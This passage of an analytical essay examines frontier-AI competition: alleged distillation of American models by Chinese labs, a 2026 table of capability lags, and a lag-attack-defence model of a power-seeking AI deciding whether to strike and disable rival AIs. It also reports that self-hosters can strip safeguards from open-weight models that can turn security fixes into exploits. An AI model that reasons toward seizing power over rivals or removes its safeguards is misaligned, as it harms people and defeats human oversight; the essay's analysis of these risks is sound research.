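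The alleged distillation differs so much in scale between the three companies that it can't explain all their progress equally well. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have obtained around 100 billion tokens, or about 7,700 per exchange. At that length, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would come to 1.2 billion tokens, less than a third of the amount needed to distil R1. Those exchanges could have helped with particular skills but probably not much more.

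The argument became political in July, when Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the best American models in a test of front-end coding. White House adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Several AI experts replied that he had not justified the claim and that nobody holds copyright in a model's outputs (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). A Moonshot employee joked that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable 5 went public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July.

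The joke isn't a strong defence, because Fable 5 first went on sale on 9 June, before the US government's order took it offline, and returned on 1 July. A developer can also add distilled data near the end of training, which takes much less time than training a model from scratch. So Moonshot could have distilled Fable 5, but this doesn't show that it did.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put China about four months behind and declined to confirm that Moonshot had used distillation. But at the end of September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both have a commercial interest in the question, and Anthropic also cites distillation as a reason for stricter export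 controls on chips. Their evidence comes mostly from their own account records, which outsiders can't check.

### Whether a follower that copies can overtake

A follower can't copy a skill until the leader's model is available. It then has to collect answers, train its own model and test it. Anthropic says MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of release, so collection can start within a day. Even so, a developer that only copied would always be at least a few weeks behind.

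It would also have trouble with skills the leader's model won't demonstrate. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 did much worse than the leading American models at exploiting software flaws, and suggests that distillation may be the reason. That would make sense if closed models often refuse to help with cyberattacks, because a model can't learn those skills from refusals. The explanation is uncertain, and the US government's estimate of K3's cyber capability relied on one benchmark of 41 tasks.

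A follower needs its own ideas to overtake the leaders. Copying can free up money and chips to look for new ideas, and reinforcement learning can take a model beyond the answers it first learned from. DeepSeek has invented widely admired methods that save compute, and K3's success in front-end coding shows that a follower can take the lead in a particular skill. But leaders can test more ideas because they have more chips, and Epoch AI notes that organisations with plenty of compute produced most of the biggest innovations, including the transformer and reasoning models. It thinks it is unlikely but possible that a follower will overtake the leaders across the board.

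Leaders could make copying harder by keeping their best models for themselves or for selected customers. They would lose sales, so this makes sense only if a longer lead is worth more to them than the lost revenue.

### How many developers are close behind

Eight points on Epoch AI's index corresponded to about four months, by a rough count from the scores it published for individual models in May 2026.

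| Developer | Best model listed | Score | Points behind the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | 2.7 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.2 | 3.2 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 155.1 | 4.2 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | 7.8 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.6 Max | 150.2 | 9.2 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.1 | 149.9 | 9.4 |

By this count, four American developers were within about two months of each other and three Chinese ones were four to five months behind. The margins of error are several points wide, so the exact order is uncertain. Amazon joined the group in December, about six months behind, and DeepSeek was not far outside it.

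That makes at least eight developers within about half a year of the leader, which is a lot for an industry with such high costs. But they aren't fully independent, since some may rely on the leaders' outputs and all eight answer to either the American or the Chinese government.

### The lag-attack-defence model

How much power a leader gains from being some months ahead depends largely on how that lead compares with the time needed to use it. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein compare the two times by imagining an AI that seeks power for itself and wants to disable every rival before any of them can stop it. A second power-seeking AI begins to develop later and tries to protect itself.

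Their model has four durations. Takeoff time, TT, is how long an AI needs after it first exists to start acting on its own and become able to plan an attack or a defence. Attack time, AT, is how long it then takes to prepare and carry out an attack. Defence time, DT, is the same for a defence, and LT is the lag between the two AIs. Counting from the moment the first AI exists, its attack is ready after TT + AT and the second AI's defence is ready after LT + TT + DT. Takeoff time appears on both sides and cancels out, so the first AI prevails if

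AT < LT + DT

Their first example has an average lag of 60, an attack time of 6 and a defence time of 3. They give no units, but we can read the numbers as days. The attack is ready on day 6 and the defence on day 63, so the first AI wins easily. In the second example, the lag is 15 days, the attack time is 30 and the defence time is 3, so the defence is ready on day 18, 12 days before the attack.

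Each duration is uncertain, so it is modelled as normally distributed. In the second example the standard deviations are 3, 3 and 1 days, so the standard deviation of the 12-day margin is √(9 + 9 + 1), or 4.4 days. To succeed, the attack would have to overcome a margin of 2.75 standard deviations, so the chance of a single winner is about 0.3 per cent. In the first example that chance is practically 100 per cent.

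### Lags of three and six months

The measured lags suggest trying 90 and 180 days. The table assumes that a defence takes 30 days.

| Time to attack | Lag of 90 days (defence ready on day 120) | Lag of 180 days (defence ready on day 210) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | Leader prevails | Leader prevails |
| 5 months | Follower is safe | Leader prevails |
| 2 years | Follower is safe | Follower is safe |

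Doubling the lag changes the result only in the middle row. In general, it matters only if an attack takes 90 to 180 days longer than a defence. A three-month lead would be more than enough if a few weeks of cyberattacks could permanently disable a rival, but even six months would be far too short if the leader first had to build factories, weapons or a large army of robots.

That conclusion depends heavily on a quick defence. If the defence also took two years, then with a 90-day lag it would be ready on day 820, 90 days after the leader's two-year attack. Whenever a defence takes longer than an attack, the first AI wins however short the lag is. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think this could well be true of cyber conflict, at least when both sides spend little. If a program has 100 flaws and each side finds one at random, the defender has only a 1 per cent chance of fixing the flaw the attacker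 found. A defender who can afford to find nearly all the flaws is in a much better position.

The lag in the formula is also the closest rival's, which may be much shorter than the best open-weight model's. Google DeepMind's score in May was 2.7 points below OpenAI's, or about six weeks of progress at the usual rate. If defence then took another 30 days, OpenAI would have had to complete an attack within about ten weeks. Secret progress could make either lag longer, and automated research could make each week of a lead more valuable.

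### Would the leader strike?

In the basic model, the first AI always attacks. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein relax this by letting the AI weigh the possible outcomes. Suppose it values victory at 100, a failed attack at 0 and peaceful coexistence at 80. It should then attack only if its chance of winning is above 80 per cent. If it values coexistence at 10, a chance above 10 per cent is enough. They expect a power-seeking AI to value victory far more than coexistence, so they think it would usually attack unless failure carried a heavy penalty, such as retaliation or the loss of valuable trade.

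They also doubt that the two sides could reach a bargain, because each has reasons to misrepresent its strength and the leader might attack even after the follower made concessions. Unlike a rogue AI, a company run by people has customers in other countries, employees who might refuse to take part and a government that can arrest its managers. The model therefore fits a rogue AI better than a company, unless a few people in the company control very capable AI and are willing to break the law.

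Uncertainty should also discourage an attack, because a developer that doesn't know what its rivals have kept private can't be sure it is ahead. Every additional rival makes complete victory harder. If the leader had a 90 per cent chance of defeating each of seven rivals, and the contests were independent, it would have a 48 per cent chance of defeating them all.

### One decisive attack and no response from states

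In the model, a successful attack disables a rival permanently and a completed defence protects it permanently. Real conflicts are rarely so final. A company that loses a data centre can restore its model from a backup, and thousands of people may already have copies of an open-weight model. If the leader needed several rounds of attacks, its rivals would keep improving between them.

But this assumption can also understate the leader's advantage. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein discuss an example from Bostrom in which a project is six months ahead. Its AI takes nine months to get from human level to the "crossover" point and only three more to reach strong superintelligence. The leader therefore reaches strong superintelligence in month 12, three months before the follower reaches the crossover. In the basic model this acceleration makes no difference, because takeoff time cancels out. It would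 matter a lot if the chance of a successful attack depended on how much more capable the attacker was.

Leaving out states is probably the model's largest simplification. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein set aside the possibility of people detecting and disabling a dangerous AI, and they think a conflict between AI and humanity would be more like a conventional war. A state with nuclear weapons can retaliate before its own developers catch up. In the model's terms, part of its defence is ready from the start, so the lag gives the attacker no extra time against that part. States can also act against a developer long before a war, as the American government did with its June 2026 order to Anthropic.

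A state could instead back the leader with chips, intelligence and military force. The important lag would then be between countries. The measured lag between the United States and China in 2026 was roughly four to eight months, and neither could expect to prepare an attack without the other responding.

### Whether many powers are safer than one

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein prefer many powers partly because some of the AIs would probably share humanity's values. They add that even if most of the AIs did not, people could gain influence by joining coalitions, as small countries do. A single hostile superintelligence would not need coalition partners.

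They also see a drawback in having more developers, which is the most obvious way to get many powers. It would shorten the lags between developers, but it would also make it harder for humanity to agree not to build power-seeking AI at all, and harder to find and disable any that appeared.

The strongest counterargument is that one dangerous actor may be enough to cause a disaster. If each developer or user with a very capable model had a 1 per cent chance per year of causing a disaster, and the risks were independent, the yearly chance of at least one would be about 5 per cent with five of them and 39 per cent with 50. Even 49 well-intentioned others would help only if they could stop the attack or limit the damage.

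Open-weight models make this concern more immediate. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks or sensitive biology tasks in one evaluation. CAISI found that the model refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but people who run it themselves can remove such safeguards. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before Firefox users received the update, for about $1,000 each. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) agrees with Western cybersecurity agencies that it is too late to keep such abilities from malicious users.

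The lag gives defenders time to prepare. AISI points out that they can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards. This works only if defenders get access early and act on what they find within a few months.

Both sides of this dispute therefore depend on how fast attacks are compared with defences. If attacks are much faster, a leader could overpower its rivals even with a short lead, but a world with many developers would also be dangerous, because any one of them could do great harm before the rest responded. If defences are fast, many developers can coexist and contain an occasional hostile one. The answer may differ between threats, since a software company can sometimes release a fix within days, while a new vaccine takes months to develop and produce.
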